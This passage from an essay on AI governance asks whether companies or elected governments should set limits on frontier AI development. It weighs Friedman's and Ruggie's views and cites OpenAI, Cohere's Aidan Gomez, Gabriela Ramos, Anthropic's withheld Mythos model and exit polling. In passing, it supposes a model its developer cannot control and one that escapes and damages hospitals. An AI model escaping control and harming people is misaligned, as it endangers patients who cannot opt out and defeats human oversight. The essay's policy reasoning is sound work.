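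Friedman and Ruggie would agree more often if governments had already made good rules. They disagree most about matters the law doesn't cover, which include most frontier training. Friedman's reason for deference is weaker in these cases because he was defending obedience to rules that voters could make and change, and a mistake with AI might leave voters no time to do either.

### Who should set the limits

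OpenAI argued in June 2026 that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's waiver on similar grounds, saying that a few companies with shared commercial interests would write the rules for everyone. Few voters would want Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide among themselves how fast science and medicine may advance.

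The objection that managers are unelected applies to companies that continue development as well as those that stop, so it doesn't by itself favour continuing. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, writes in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that companies shouldn't be the only ones "deciding how much risk our societies should accept". A developer that trains a model it can't control has made such a decision for millions of people who didn't elect its managers.

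A company's decision not to build a model binds fewer people than a decision to build it. If OpenAI declines to build a model, Google may still build it, Congress may pay someone else to, and customers can keep using what they have. If OpenAI builds a model that escapes and damages hospitals, the patients cannot opt out. The objection that nobody elected these companies to set limits is therefore fairly weak when one company restrains only itself. It is much stronger when leading companies make an agreement that would slow down everybody, or set standards that would keep newcomers out of the market.

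Withholding a model can still give a company a lot of power over others. With Mythos, Anthropic chose which organisations could find and fix their security flaws first. If only one company had a model that could design new medicines, that company would also decide who could use it. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons, letting a public body choose who gets early access, and setting a date to review the decision.

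A company doesn't necessarily defy the voters by slowing down, even though Trump has urged AI companies to keep developing. A president's encouragement isn't a law, and private companies often turn down opportunities that politicians favour. Not all voters agree with him either. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters elected majorities that want tighter rules. While Congress and the president disagree, a company that withholds a model leaves them free to overrule it later, but nobody can recall the model's weights once the company publishes them.
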